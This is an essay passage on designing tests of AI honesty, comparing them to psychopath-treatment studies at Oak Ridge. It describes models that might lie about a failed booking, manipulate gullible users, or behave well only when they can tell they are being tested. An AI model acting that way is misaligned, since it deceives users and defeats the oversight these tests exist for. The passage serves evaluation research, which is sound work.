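Tests of an AI system's conduct are informative only when the system has some temptation to deceive. A chatbot that helps somebody choose a recipe has no reason to lie, so its honesty there is no evidence that it would admit to a failed booking. Each scenario should come in two versions, one in which deception wins approval or money and one in which it gains nothing, to show the effect of temptation. Varying how much the deception would hurt the user, while keeping the gain the same, would then give a rough measure of the system's concern for the user. A system with no concern would behave the same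 way whether the lie cost the user five dollars or his savings.

Testers should also deliberately include susceptible people rather than rely on a random sample to contain them. Williams and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that were nearly identical except that one user was independent and the other gullible, then compared the replies. This test is easy to run and detects behaviour that averages hide. They also found that the developer is in the best position to look for the harmful behaviour, because it may appear only in conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't see.

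To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,150 conversations with each version of the model. That is manageable for an AI system, whereas the Oak Ridge comparison had 92 psychopathic men in total. But even thousands of conversations with one trained copy only show how that copy behaves. Two runs of the same training can turn out differently, so researchers need to repeat the training several times from the start to learn whether it tends to cause harm.

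The judge that trained a model should not also evaluate its conduct. At Oak Ridge and in the Ontario sex offender programme, police records gave an independent check on therapists' opinions. For an AI system, the equivalent is evidence that its approval ratings can't affect, such as whether a booking exists or a payment arrived.

A patient who knows he is being assessed can behave well until he gets out, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could do something similar. This problem has no good solution yet, but testers can make scenarios more realistic and check them against records of real use, with users' permission. They should also repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, because if 36 questionnaire items can change a model's answers about harming people, an earlier good result may no longer apply.
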